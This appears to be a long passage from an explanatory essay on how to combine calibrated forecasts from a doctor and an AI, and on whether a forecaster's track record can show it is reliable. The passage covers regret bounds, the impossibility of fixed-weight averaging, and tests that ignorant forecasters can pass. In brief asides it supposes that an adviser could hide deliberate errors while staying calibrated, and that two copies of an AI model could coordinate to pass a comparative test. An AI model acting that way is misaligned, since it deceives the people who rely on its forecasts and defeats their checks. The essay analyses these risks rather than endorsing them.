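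Knowing much more about each agent separately does not solve this. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, assumed a decision-maker who knows exactly how likely each source is to give each signal when the answer is yes and when it is no, but not how the sources are related. They proved that with two possible truths and two possible actions, no rule has a higher guaranteed payoff than using the best source and ignoring the rest. If one source is strictly the best and no signal is conclusive, every rule that also uses another source has a lower guaranteed payoff. The result holds for any payoffs, so it covers decisions where missing an illness is worse than treating a healthy patient.

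In their example, half the patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. Of the Covid patients, 90% cough and 50% have a fever. Of the flu patients, 50% cough and 10% have a fever. Treating everyone who coughs is worth (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) / 2 = 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone with a fever is worth 6.5.

The value of treating anyone who has either symptom depends on how the symptoms are related within each disease. It is 8.75 if they are independent, and 10 if every Covid patient has at least one symptom and every flu patient with a fever also coughs. It is only 7.5 if every Covid patient with a fever also coughs and no flu patient with a fever does. A guideline based on coughing alone is worth 8.5 in all three cases.

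Even without seeing any outcomes, the hospital could learn how often each combination of forecasts occurs. The theorem excludes this information because it covers only strategies based on the forecasts for the case at hand. Guo and colleagues proved that a decision-maker who knows these frequencies, and knows that the agents are calibrated, can guarantee a result at least as good as the best agent's, and sometimes a better one.

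In one ward, the doctor gives ten patients a 30% chance of pneumonia, so three of them must be ill. The AI is certain that three specific patients among the ten are ill, so the other seven must be healthy. The same reasoning applies in the other ward with the roles exchanged, so the hospital can classify all 76 patients correctly without seeing a diagnosis.

Nobody has to be certain for this to work. Guo and colleagues describe two calibrated weather forecasters. Over 90 days, the first gives a 1/3 chance of rain on the first 60 days and 2/3 on the last 30. The second gives 2/3 on the first 30 days and 1/3 on the last 60. Because the second forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 20 of the first 30 days. Because the first is calibrated, it rains on 20 of the last 30 days and on only 20 of the first 60, so days 31 to 60 must all be dry. Someone who prepares for rain in the first and last 30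 days but not the middle 30 is right on 70 days, while someone who follows either forecaster alone is right on 60.

Usually, though, several joint distributions fit the frequencies, and the decision-maker has to choose the rule with the best worst case across those distributions. The decision-maker can always follow the best agent, so the guarantee is never worse than what that agent achieves alone. Guo and colleagues also showed that one can learn the frequencies along the way, provided that each new case comes from the same stable mix of combinations.

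### Whether bad settings are common

The theorem does not say how common bad settings are, and one could fairly object that the two wards look contrived.

With two agents, a rule that accepts any answer they agree on does worse than the doctor only if it is wrong in most of the cases where it sides with the AI against the doctor. The same holds with the roles reversed, so to do worse than both agents, the rule must be wrong in most of the cases of each kind. In the two wards, the rule of following the more confident agent sides with each agent against the other ten times, and it is wrong in seven of each ten.

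If the agents' errors were unrelated, both being wrong at once would be surprising. When the errors are independent given the true diagnosis and half of all patients are ill, following the more confident of two agents is the best possible way to use their forecasts.

A user who cannot check outcomes does not know which kind of setting they are in, because the forecasts look the same either way, as in hospitals A and B. Calling the bad settings rare requires knowing how often similar agents have been wrong together in cases with known outcomes.

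Some evidence suggests that users cannot count on gains from combining their judgments with a model's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derived conditions on the correlation between a person's errors and a model's under which the two together do better than either alone. Across a range of real forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet those conditions by default, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's helped only a little. This does not show that the theorem's bad settings are common, because a pair that fails to beat its better member may still do better than its worse one.

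How much weight to give the worst case depends on the decision and on the partner. De Oliveira and colleagues recommend planning for it when relationships between sources are hard to establish and worst-case performance is the main concern, giving public guidelines and the design of AI agents as examples. A hospital that treats patients with either symptom could reasonably risk 7.5 for the chance of 8.75, rather than take a sure 8.5. The argument that bad settings are rare fails with a strategic adviser, because such an adviser can conceal deliberate errors by staying well calibrated, and so produce a bad setting however rarely honest agents would.

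### More than two possible answers

Many diagnoses are not a choice between yes and no. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to three or more classes.

Part of the result still holds with three possible diagnoses. The two-ward example can include a third diagnosis that no patient has and that both agents give a probability of zero. Averaging the forecasts and choosing the most likely diagnosis, or following the more confident agent, still does worse than both agents. It is an open question whether a reliable rule must always follow the same agent. Such a rule might be able to follow the doctor when the choice is between pneumonia and bronchitis, and the AI when it is between pneumonia and heart failure.

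The results of de Oliveira and colleagues offer some hope that combining sources can help. They add a flu treatment to their example, so the decision-maker can give either treatment, both or neither. Using one symptom for both treatments guarantees 15 per patient. Using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees 17, however the symptoms are related. With three or more possible truths, several sources can be useful even when there are only two actions. But their decision-maker knows how each source behaves for each disease, and so which source is best for which comparison. The strategies in the theorem of Peng and colleagues cannot rely on that knowledge.

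### Imperfect calibration and near-certainty

Real agents are never perfectly calibrated, but allowing for miscalibration cannot make a failing rule succeed. The possible settings still include those with perfectly calibrated agents, and the rule still fails in at least one of them.

Some of the guarantees don't depend on calibration. Always following the same agent gives that agent's accuracy, choosing an agent by coin toss gives the mean accuracy in expectation, and the squared-error identity holds for any forecasts. Calculating an agent's accuracy from its own forecasts requires calibration, because an overconfident agent will appear more accurate than it is. A hospital that uses this calculation to choose between agents may therefore choose the less accurate one.

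Reasoning from the frequencies of forecasts is also vulnerable to error, but small errors may not matter. In the two wards, the hospital concluded that seven of the ten patients the doctor put at 30% were healthy. If five of the ten are ill, two of those seven are ill, and leaving all seven untreated is still the better choice. Treating them becomes better only if at least seven of the ten are ill.

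Guo and colleagues give a general bound in which the guarantee weakens in proportion to the calibration error. If every forecast is within ε of the true frequency, the guaranteed accuracy is at most 2ε below that of the best agent. For forecasts within five percentage points, that allows a loss of up to ten points, which could easily be larger than the difference in accuracy between the doctor and the AI.

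Calibration errors matter most near 0% and 100%, where one agent may overrule another. Take the earlier rule of following the doctor unless the AI is at least 99% sure. If the AI is that sure about a share s of patients, and its error rate on them is up to ε higher than its forecasts imply, then

loss compared with the doctor ≤ (0.01 + ε) × s

If the AI is that sure about 40% of patients and its error rate for those patients is up to four percentage points too high, the hospital loses at most two percentage points.

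This limits the damage but does not show that the AI's corrections are accurate. In the earlier example with 741 patients, the AI was perfectly calibrated, yet all seven corrections it made with 99% confidence were wrong.

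## Other proofs that forecasts alone do not show how to combine them

Peng and colleagues compare a rule for combining forecasts with the least accurate agent. Older research compares such rules with the best forecast anyone could make from everything the agents know, and also proves limits on rules that use only the forecasts.

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, begin with three weather services that put the chance of rain in Tel Aviv one Friday at 60%, 77% and 90%. They imagine an *ignorant aggregator*, who sees only the forecasts for a single question. The aggregator doesn't know the information structure, meaning how common rain is, what each service observes, and how those observations relate to the weather and to each other. The services are honest and draw the correct conclusion from what they observe, so each is calibrated.

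The benchmark is an *omniscient expert*, who knows the information structure and sees everything the agents saw, but may not know the outcome. If it rains on half of all days and nobody has observed anything useful, the expert also forecasts a 50% chance of rain.

Regret here is the largest amount by which the rule's squared error exceeds the omniscient expert's in any information structure. In each structure, that amount equals the mean squared difference between their forecasts. A rule whose forecast always differs from the omniscient expert's by ten percentage points therefore has a regret of 0.01.

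### The two-coin example

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. The doctor sees only the first, the AI sees only the second, and each forecasts whether the coins show different faces. Both always say 50%, because the chance is 50% whichever face they see. Both are calibrated, and what they saw, taken together, always gives the answer. Blood transfusions work a little like this, since neither the donor's blood type nor the patient's is enough on its own to tell whether the blood is safe for the patient.

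Both agents forecast 50% on every toss, so the aggregator can do no better than forecast 50% too, for a squared error of 1/4. The omniscient expert's error is zero, so no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4. Always forecasting 50%, whatever the agents report, guarantees a regret of at most 1/4, so no way of using their forecasts has a better worst case.

One could object that the comparison is unfair, because the omniscient expert sees the coins and the forecasts contain no trace of them. But Arieli and colleagues show that the regret stays as high against someone who knows the information structure and sees only the forecasts. A constructed example with two more hospitals, each with 10,000 patients, shows how:

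| Forecasts of doctor and AI | Patients in hospital C | Ill in C | Patients in hospital D | Ill in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 51% | 2,601 | all | 2,401 | none |
| One 51%, the other 49% | 4,998 | none | 4,998 | all |
| Both 49% | 2,401 | all | 2,601 | none |

If the mixed cases split evenly between the two agents, both agents are calibrated in both hospitals. Anyone who knows which hospital a patient is in can diagnose every patient from the two forecasts, but a rule that isn't given the hospital has a regret of at least 0.2498 in one of them.

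### When one agent knows everything the other knows

Much better guarantees are possible if the aggregator can rule out such cases. Suppose a specialist reads everything a family doctor has written and then orders one more test, and the aggregator knows that one of the two is better informed but not which one.

Averaging has a regret of 0.0625 here. Its worst case occurs when a family doctor always says 50% and a specialist always knows the answer. The average is then 25% or 75%, which is always 25 points off.

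Following the more extreme forecast would be right every time in that case, but the rule does worse in another. Suppose the family doctor gives half the patients a 20% chance of being ill. The specialist finds that five in seven of them are certainly healthy and gives the other two in seven a 70% chance. The family doctor gives the remaining half of the patients an 80% chance, and the specialist finds that five in seven of those are certainly ill and gives the rest a 30% chance. When the forecasts are 20% and 70%, the rule follows the 20% because it is further from 50%, even though the specialist has already taken account of everything behind that forecast. The rule is 50 points off for two patients in seven, so its regret is at least 2/7 × 0.25, or about 0.0714. Averaging has a regret of only 0.025 in the same setting.

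An agent can be less certain because it knows more. The specialist's extra test revealed a reason for doubt that the family doctor did not know about.

Arieli and colleagues found the best possible rule for this situation. It gives more weight to forecasts nearer 0% or 100%, but less than the rule of following the more extreme forecast does. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, it returns 57%. Its regret is 0.0225, the same as being 15 points off in every case. No rule can do better, because when the forecasts are about 19% and 81%, either agent could be the specialist. The aggregator's best answer is then 50%, which is 31 points off whichever agent is the specialist, and this can happen for 24% of patients.

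### Independent information and an unknown base rate

Suppose instead that the agents' observations are independent given the true answer. The correct combined forecast then depends only on the two forecasts and the *prior*, the share of all cases in which the answer is yes. Its odds are the product of the two forecasts' odds, divided by the odds of the prior.

Suppose the forecasts are 30% and 80%. If half of such patients have pneumonia, the answer is 63%, and if 10% have it, the answer is 94%. If 30% have it, the answer is 80%, because the 30% forecast only repeats the base rate. If 80% have it, the answer is 30%, because the 80% forecast now repeats the base rate.

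An aggregator who doesn't know the prior can guess it. Arieli and colleagues guess that it is the average of the two forecasts, which is reasonable because a calibrated agent's forecasts average out to the prior over many cases. This gives 58% here and guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260. They lowered the regret to 0.0250 by adjusting the guess slightly. In *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) then treated the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the information structure, and computed a rule with a regret of 0.0226. No rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225.

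In the worst case, having more agents increases regret. Arieli and colleagues proved that with n agents whose information is independent and equally good, every rule has a regret of at least 1/4 − 3√(log n / n). This bound is weak for small groups and passes 0.2 only with tens of thousands of agents, but as n grows it approaches 1/4, the regret of always forecasting 50%.

Two clinics from their argument show why. In both, every doctor forecasts either 25% or 75%.

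| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that a doctor says 75% about an ill patient | 3 in 4 | 27 in 28 |
| Chance that a doctor says 75% about a healthy patient | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |

The doctors are calibrated in both clinics. If a thousand of them examine a patient and about 750 say 75%, the patient is almost certainly ill in clinic 1 and almost certainly healthy in clinic 2. An aggregator who knew the prior could tell the clinics apart, but without it, forecasts from another thousand doctors don't help. The proof adds more clinics until nearly every pattern of forecasts is consistent with the patient being either ill or healthy.

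Majority voting also does badly in Clinic 2. Each doctor there is right 75% of the time, but a majority vote of three doctors is right only 74.4% of the time, and a vote of very many doctors only 70%, because most doctors lean the wrong way on every healthy patient. A vote can therefore do worse than every one of its voters even when their judgments are independent given the truth.

In all this work, the truth is yes or no, and enough information would reveal it. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, consider events that stay uncertain even to someone who knows everything relevant. For example, the state of the atmosphere might make the chance of rain either 30% or 70%, and the aggregator doesn't know these two values. If 70% is the highest possible chance of rain, two independent forecasts of 70% should be combined into a forecast of 70%, though they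 would normally justify a higher one, about 84% if the prior is 50%.

Chen and colleagues proved that this makes the problem strictly harder when the agents' information is independent, although not by much. The existing rules they tested in the new setting all had a regret above 0.03. Their own rule, which adds up the forecasts' log-odds with fixed weights, had a regret of 0.0255.

| What the aggregator may assume | Lowest regret a rule can guarantee |
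|---|---|
| Nothing about the information structure | 0.25 |
| One agent knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 |
| Two agents, independent given the truth | 0.0225 to 0.0226 |
| The same, but the event stays uncertain | 0.0234 to 0.0255 |
| Very many agents, independent given the truth | approaches 0.25 |

The paper also considers an aggregator who knows how often each agent gives each forecast. If one agent knows everything the other knows, the aggregator can identify the better-informed agent and follow it, so the regret is zero. With no restriction on the information structure, the regret is still 1/4. In the two-coin example, the aggregator learns only that both agents always say 50%.

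### Information with diminishing returns

Combining forecasts fails in the two-coin example because each agent's information is useless alone and settles the answer only when combined with the other's. Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* covers the opposite case, where each further agent adds no more than the one before. They score a rule by the share of the achievable gain it captures, where 0 means no better than knowing only the prior and 1 means as good as the omniscient expert. Every rule scores 0 at best in the two-coin example.

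The weaker of their two conditions requires only these diminishing returns in squared error. Under this condition, no rule can guarantee more than choosing an agent at random, which achieves half of the possible gain when there are two agents. Suppose both agents know the answer on half of all days and are in the two-coin situation on the other half. One agent alone achieves half of the possible gain and the second adds the other half, so the condition is only just met. The aggregator achieves only half of the gain, because both forecasts are 50% on the two-coin days.

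The stronger condition excludes this case. It requires that if one agent's information became known to everybody, every group of agents could predict every other group's forecast at least as well as before. Under this condition, averaging two forecasts guarantees 0.706 of the gain, the most any rule can guarantee without knowing the prior. This works because averaging removes much of the error when the forecasts differ a lot, and when they are close together, each was already fairly good.

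An aggregator who knows the prior can guarantee 0.760 by *extremizing*, or moving the average further from the prior. No rule can guarantee more, because two information structures that require different combinations can produce the same forecasts. With seven agents, averaging guarantees only 0.248 and extremizing only 0.314, because the omniscient expert gains from every additional agent's information.

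A model in Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, shows where extremizing comes from. Suppose the success rate of a new treatment could equally well be anything from 0% to 100%, so the prior for the next patient is 50%. The doctor has seen it work for six of eight patients and says 70%. The AI has seen it work for seven of eight other patients and says 80%. Someone who had seen all 16 patients would say 14/18, or 78%, and one can get this from the forecasts:

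(10/18) × 0.7 + (10/18) × 0.8 − (2/18) × 0.5 = 14/18

The prior has a negative weight because both forecasts already include it, so adding them counts it twice. The simple average of 75% is therefore too close to 50%. If both agents had seen seven successes, both would say 80%, and the correct combined forecast would be 83%, higher than either.

### Why the right answer cannot always lie between the forecasts

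Philosophers came to a similar result by asking how far one can defer to two experts at once. Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, describes a person who listens to two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, and wants to meet four conditions:

- The person is not certain that Al and Bert will give the same forecast.
- On learning only that Al's forecast is a, the person believes in rain to degree a.
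- On learning only that Bert's forecast is b, the person believes in rain to degree b.
- On learning both, the person believes in rain to degree αa + βb, where the weights α and β are fixed, positive and add up to 1.

Each condition looks modest, but nobody whose beliefs follow the laws of probability can meet all four. Suppose Al says a. By the second condition, the person's belief is a. By the fourth, it must also equal αa plus β times the forecast the person expects from Bert. Both can hold only if the person expects Bert to say a too. In the same way, if Bert says b, the person must expect Al to say b. Writing A and B for the two forecasts and E for the expected value, this gives E[AB] = E[A²] and E[AB] = E[B²], so

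E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

The squared difference can average zero only if Al and Bert always agree, which contradicts the first condition.

Dawid and colleagues had already proved this in 1995, and they point out that trusting a forecaster in this way has the same mathematical form as long-run calibration. So if two calibrated agents ever disagree, no average of their forecasts with fixed positive weights matches the true frequency for every pair of forecasts.

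Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, extended the result to rules whose weights change from case to case. Their proof covers every rule that returns a value strictly between two forecasts when they differ and returns the shared forecast when they agree. They assume that each agent uses only finitely many forecasts.

The argument starts with the highest forecast that either agent ever gives, say 80% by the AI. The rule returns less than 80% whenever the doctor says less, and it never returns more than 80%. If the doctor sometimes said less and the rule were right for every pair, fewer than 80% of the AI's 80% cases would turn out yes, and the AI would not be calibrated. The doctor must therefore also say 80% in all these cases. The same argument then applies to the next highest forecast in the remaining cases, and so on until no disagreements are left.

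Gallow suggests that the person can avoid the problem by deferring to neither forecaster individually, or by ranking them and letting one's opinion completely override the other's. The second option is much like always following agent k in the theorem of Peng and colleagues.

Wroński and Gyenis consider a third option, a combined forecast that lies outside the range of the individual forecasts. In their example, a parent wants to know whether a child with a peanut allergy ate a cookie with peanut filling. One teacher remembers only the cookie's colour and says 40% or 60%, and the other remembers only its shape and says 30% or 70%. If the combined forecast always falls between theirs, the parent can't fully trust the second teacher, because the result is always less extreme than her forecast. Multiplying the odds allows the parent to trust both, and turns forecasts of 60% and 70% into 78%.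 But they show that this rule fails for other pairs of experts, for whom averaging would work better.

These results are about getting every pair of forecasts exactly right. A rule that doesn't do this may still be useful. For example, averaging lowered the squared error in the two wards with 76 patients.

### How far apart calibrated agents can be

Calibration does put some limit on disagreement. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) examines how often two calibrated agents can differ by a very large amount, such as 90 percentage points or more. When they do, one agent must be at 10% or lower and the other at 90% or higher, so exactly one of them is wrong. A calibrated agent is wrong in at most 10% of the cases where it is that sure. Each agent can therefore be the wrong one in at most 10% of all cases, so they can differ this much in at most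 20%.

Burdzy and Pal (2019) proved in *Contradictory Predictions* that two calibrated agents differ by 1 − δ or more in at most a share 2δ/(1 + δ) of cases, if δ is below one half, and that this limit is exact. For gaps of at least 90 points, the limit is about 18%. Eleven patients, two of them ill, are enough to reach it. The doctor gives one ill patient a 100% chance of being ill and each of the other ten patients a 10% chance. The AI does the same, but gives the 100% to the other ill patient. Their forecasts then differ by 90 points for both ill patients, which is two cases in eleven.

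A hospital could use this limit to detect miscalibration without knowing any diagnoses. If its doctor and its AI differed by 90 points in a third of a large number of cases, at least one would have to be miscalibrated, although the hospital could not tell which. But there is no such limit for gaps of 50 points, like the one between 30% and 80%. Calibrated agents can differ by that much in every case if one always says 50% and the other always says 0% or 100% and is right.

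The pattern of forecasts also does not show how much the agents know together. Dawid and colleagues show that when forecasts vary continuously, any pattern two calibrated agents produce is consistent with a rule that turns each pair of forecasts into a certain and correct answer. The aggregator can't rule out that such a rule exists, and may have no way to find it.

### Outputs that stay between the inputs

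*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) studies teams that combine forecasts two at a time. For example, an assistant might combine a forecast with an AI's, and a senior doctor might then combine the result with a third forecast. Ferrario proves that on yes-or-no questions, no such team achieves complementarity if each step returns a forecast between its two inputs, whatever the order of the steps.

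This result is much weaker than it sounds because its benchmark is unusually demanding. Ferrario uses whichever agent came closest in each case, rather than the best single agent overall. If the forecasts are 30% and 80%, the benchmark is 80% when the patient is ill and 30% when the patient is healthy. No forecast between 30% and 80% can be closer to the truth. The proof doesn't apply when agents estimate a quantity such as blood pressure, because the true value can lie between their estimates. Estimates of 110 and 130 average to 120, which may be exactly right. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that go beyond the range of the forecasts.

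Only someone who knows the outcome can pick the closer agent every time. Suppose two agents give forecasts of 30% and 80% for each patient in a group, half the patients are ill, and nobody knows anything more about them. The best possible forecast is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. The case-by-case benchmark, which uses the closer forecast for each patient, has an average squared error of 0.065. Even the omniscient expert of Arieli and colleagues could not match it.

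Ferrario shows that this case-by-case benchmark is always at least as hard to beat as the best single agent, and can be much harder. For the 76 patients, averaging achieves complementarity in squared error by the usual definition but not by Ferrario's, since its error is about 0.073, compared with 0.017 for the benchmark.

### Best possible, best member and worst member

The other proofs use three benchmarks, and a rule's success depends heavily on which one applies.

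| Benchmark | Squared error with two coins | Squared error for the 76 patients | What a fixed rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 0 | 0 | No regret below 0.25 without restrictions |
| Best member | 0.25 | 0.101 | No rule matches it in every setting |
| Worst member | 0.25 | 0.101 | Averaging matches it in squared error, but not in yes-or-no decisions |

The result of Arieli and colleagues and the theorem of Peng and colleagues do not imply each other. With the two coins, every rule falls short of the best possible forecast by at least 0.25, but always forecasting 50% does exactly as well as each agent. Combining the forecasts this way wastes information but does no harm. With the 76 patients, combining does harm, because rounding the average forecast gives fewer correct decisions than following either agent.

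Restricting the information structure can also help a rule do at least as well as the worst member. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question, one of them knows everything the other knows, and the rule adopts any answer they agree on. Whenever the rule's answer differs from the less-informed agent's, it matches the better-informed agent's, which is the best answer their combined information allows. The rule is therefore never less accurate than the less-informed agent, even if nobody knows which agent that is.

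The worst member is the natural benchmark for a hospital worried that consulting an AI will make its decisions worse. The best possible forecast matters more to someone designing how the agents communicate. In the two-coin example, a better formula would not help, but the doctor and the AI could answer every question correctly if they told each other how their coins landed.

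## Whether a track record can establish that a forecaster is reliable

The theorem of Peng and colleagues applies to someone who has only the forecasts for the case at hand. A hospital that keeps records can also compare the AI's past forecasts with what the patients turned out to have. How much this record proves depends mainly on what the hospital can assume about the cases. If it assumes nothing, a forecaster with no knowledge can pass a very wide range of tests. If the cases are independent and come from a stable source, several hundred are enough to measure an agent's accuracy.

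### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

One weak test checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of patients who are ill. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes it without any medical knowledge. The forecaster says 50% for the first patient. After that, it says 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of ill patients so far, and 0% whenever they add up to more.

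In effect, the rule predicts that each patient will be like the one before. The sum of its forecasts is always within half a patient of the number who were ill, so after 100 patients its average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share who were ill. But if ill and healthy patients alternate, the rule is wrong about every patient after the first.

A calibration test would catch this, because it checks the 100% forecasts separately. However, Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing can also become calibrated, on any sequence of outcomes, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. This works even against an opponent who picks each patient after seeing all the earlier forecasts, as long as the opponent cannot see the next random draw. Without randomness, the opponent can prevent calibration by sending a healthy patient whenever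 the forecast will be 50% or more and an ill one otherwise.

One way for a forecaster to become calibrated is to use only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%, and to keep a tally for each of whether illness has been more or less common than that forecast implies. Illness can't be rarer than 0% or more common than 100%, so unless some tally is exactly balanced, there are two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where illness has been too common for the lower one and too rare for the higher one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, favouring the one whose tally is closer to balance. If the next patient is ill, the tally gets worse if the forecast was 40% and better if it was 50%, and a healthy patient has the opposite effect. With the right odds, these effects nearly cancel on average whether the next patient is ill or healthy. In the long run, the forecaster is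 calibrated to within roughly the spacing of the scale.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that the error of such randomized methods shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, and in general no faster, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Still, a forecaster can build a calibrated record without ever looking at a patient, and calibration is the only thing the theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes about the agents.

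### Why stricter tests do not help

The hospital could also require calibration within groups of patients, such as even-numbered patients or those who arrive after two healthy ones. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a proof that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass, at the same time, every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that the problem extends beyond calibration. A true expert is a forecaster that always gives the actual probability of the next outcome. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of cases, and a true expert passes it at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the outcomes. Then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

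With a single patient, the test cannot fail anyone who says 50%, because if it did, a true expert who correctly said 50% would fail about half the time or more. The ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 50%. With many patients, the test can fail a forecaster who says 50% throughout if the outcomes form certain unlikely patterns, so the ignorant forecaster has to randomize to avoid failing.

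The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wins by passing, and Nature, which chooses the outcomes:

1. Suppose Nature has to announce its plan first. The plan may include random draws. The forecaster can calculate the probability of each outcome from the plan and report it, which makes it a true expert, so it passes at least 95% of the time.
2. The minimax theorem covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It says that, under certain technical conditions, a side that may randomize does as well by committing to its plan first as by responding to the other side's plan.
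3. The forecaster therefore has a randomized plan that passes at least 95% of the time without knowing what Nature will do.

The argument depends on requiring the test to accept a true expert under every possible process. This requirement seems fair to the expert, but it means that for each process, some set of forecasts passes.

Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no time limit, which can fail a forecaster at any point based on the forecasts and outcomes so far. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test with a probability arbitrarily close to the one guaranteed to a true expert. Raising the fine for failing doesn't screen out ignorant forecasters, because they would accept any such contract that a true expert would accept, even if they judge it by its worst case. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) extended the result to tests that give a verdict only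 after infinitely many cases, except for some whose construction relies on the axiom of choice.

These theorems apply only if the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the hospital will choose among several tests, and gives its forecasts one case at a time. Changing either condition might prevent cheating. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) showed that there are tests a forecaster cannot cheat if it has to state at the outset what it would forecast after every possible history. But Foster and Vohra note in their survey that such a test may need an extremely large number of cases to expose an ignorant forecaster. They also describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, so cheating may take far more computing power than testing.

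A hospital may also be willing to rule out some processes. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers only processes that one can learn from data. In its test, the forecaster must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. True experts pass this test, and ignorant forecasters cannot cheat on it.

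The theorems have limited relevance to a hospital because they don't cover a simple requirement that the AI be right about 80% of patients. Some true experts would fail this test because they work on illnesses nobody can predict that well. That unpredictability also means an ignorant forecaster has no guaranteed way to pass. If illness were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the forecaster would be right about half the time however it randomized its predictions.

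The hospital cannot establish this way that the AI's forecasts are the best possible. Squared error has the same limitation. Foster and Vohra point out that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but that setting a pass mark for one would require knowing how predictable the outcomes are.

### Testing forecasters against one another

Comparing forecasters' records is much more powerful than examining one record alone. Suppose each patient's chance of being ill is either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. An AI that always says 50% is calibrated, and on its own it looks like a true expert, because without further information the outcomes are fair coin tosses. A doctor, however, can tell which patients have the 90% chance. Among the patients the doctor puts at 90%, nine in ten are ill, so the AI's forecast of 50% is wrong for them.

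A cross-calibration test checks whether a forecaster is calibrated within each combination of the forecasters' predictions. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proved in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* that a true expert always passes this test in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside a true expert fails for all but a "small" set of the processes that could generate the outcomes. This set is small in a topological sense, so the processes in it are not necessarily improbable in practice.

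*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a simpler test. The probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened are multiplied, and the forecaster with the larger product wins. In the example, the ratio of the doctor's product to the AI's is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each time the doctor leans the right way and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 each time the doctor leans the wrong way. If the doctor leans the right way for nine patients out of ten, the ratio is 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1.

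If one of the two forecasters is a true expert, this test identifies it with any desired confidence within a fixed number of cases, unless the two make nearly the same forecasts. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) proved a similar guarantee for a version that turns the ratio into a score between 0 and 1. The number of clear disagreements this version needs depends on the confidence required, but not on the forecasters or their methods.

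The earlier proof fails here because the ignorant forecaster can no longer succeed by averaging over what Nature might do. When Nature picks a probability of 90% or 10% at random, 50% is the correct forecast for someone who doesn't know which it picked, but that forecaster loses to one who does know.

However, these guarantees need a true expert among the forecasters, and neither the doctor nor the AI in the two wards with 76 patients is one. Each lacks information the other has. Their forecasting records are mirror images, so the products are equal, and the likelihood test would still be tied after a thousand such wards. Cross-calibration would fail both of them, because no patient with one forecast of 30% and one of 80% is ill. The hospital can't use either result to decide whom to follow. Kavaler and Smorodinsky make a related point about a fair coin. A comparison will rank a forecaster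 who always says 60% above one who always says 10%, although both are wrong.

According to the survey by Foster and Vohra, Olszewski and Sandroni proved that forecasters who all lack knowledge of the truth can pass any comparative test that always picks out a forecaster who knows it when there is one. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their test that two ignorant forecasters can hardly ever pass together, but it sometimes fails a true expert. It also requires that the forecasters not coordinate their random choices, and such coordination would be hard to rule out for two copies of the same AI model.

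### How many cases a stable source requires

Much of the difficulty goes away if each new patient is an independent draw from the same population and the agent treats similar patients alike. The hospital can then calculate the share of cases the agent got right and estimate how far that share is likely to be from the agent's true accuracy, without needing a theory of the illness.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds whatever the true accuracy is. After n independent cases,

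chance that the observed accuracy is off by t or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, set t = 0.05 and make the right-hand side equal to 0.05. This gives

n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8

so 738 cases are enough. Because the inequality covers every possible accuracy, it is cautious. For an agent that is right about 80% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 246. Precision is expensive in either case, and a margin of one point instead of five takes 25 times as many cases.

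As hospitals A and B showed, knowing how often patients are ill for each pair of forecasts is more useful to the hospital than knowing average accuracy. If the doctor and the AI each use ten different forecasts, there are 100 pairs, and the hospital has to estimate the rate of illness separately for each.

| What the hospital wants within five points | Cases needed | Time at ten cases a day |
|---|---|---|
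| One agent's accuracy | 738 | 74 days |
| The frequency for each of 100 pairs | 73,800 | 20 years |
| The same, with 95% confidence in all 100 at once | 165,900 | 45 years |

The last two rows assume that the cases are spread evenly over the pairs, which is optimistic. If a pair occurs in one patient in a thousand, collecting 738 cases of it would take about 738,000 patients.

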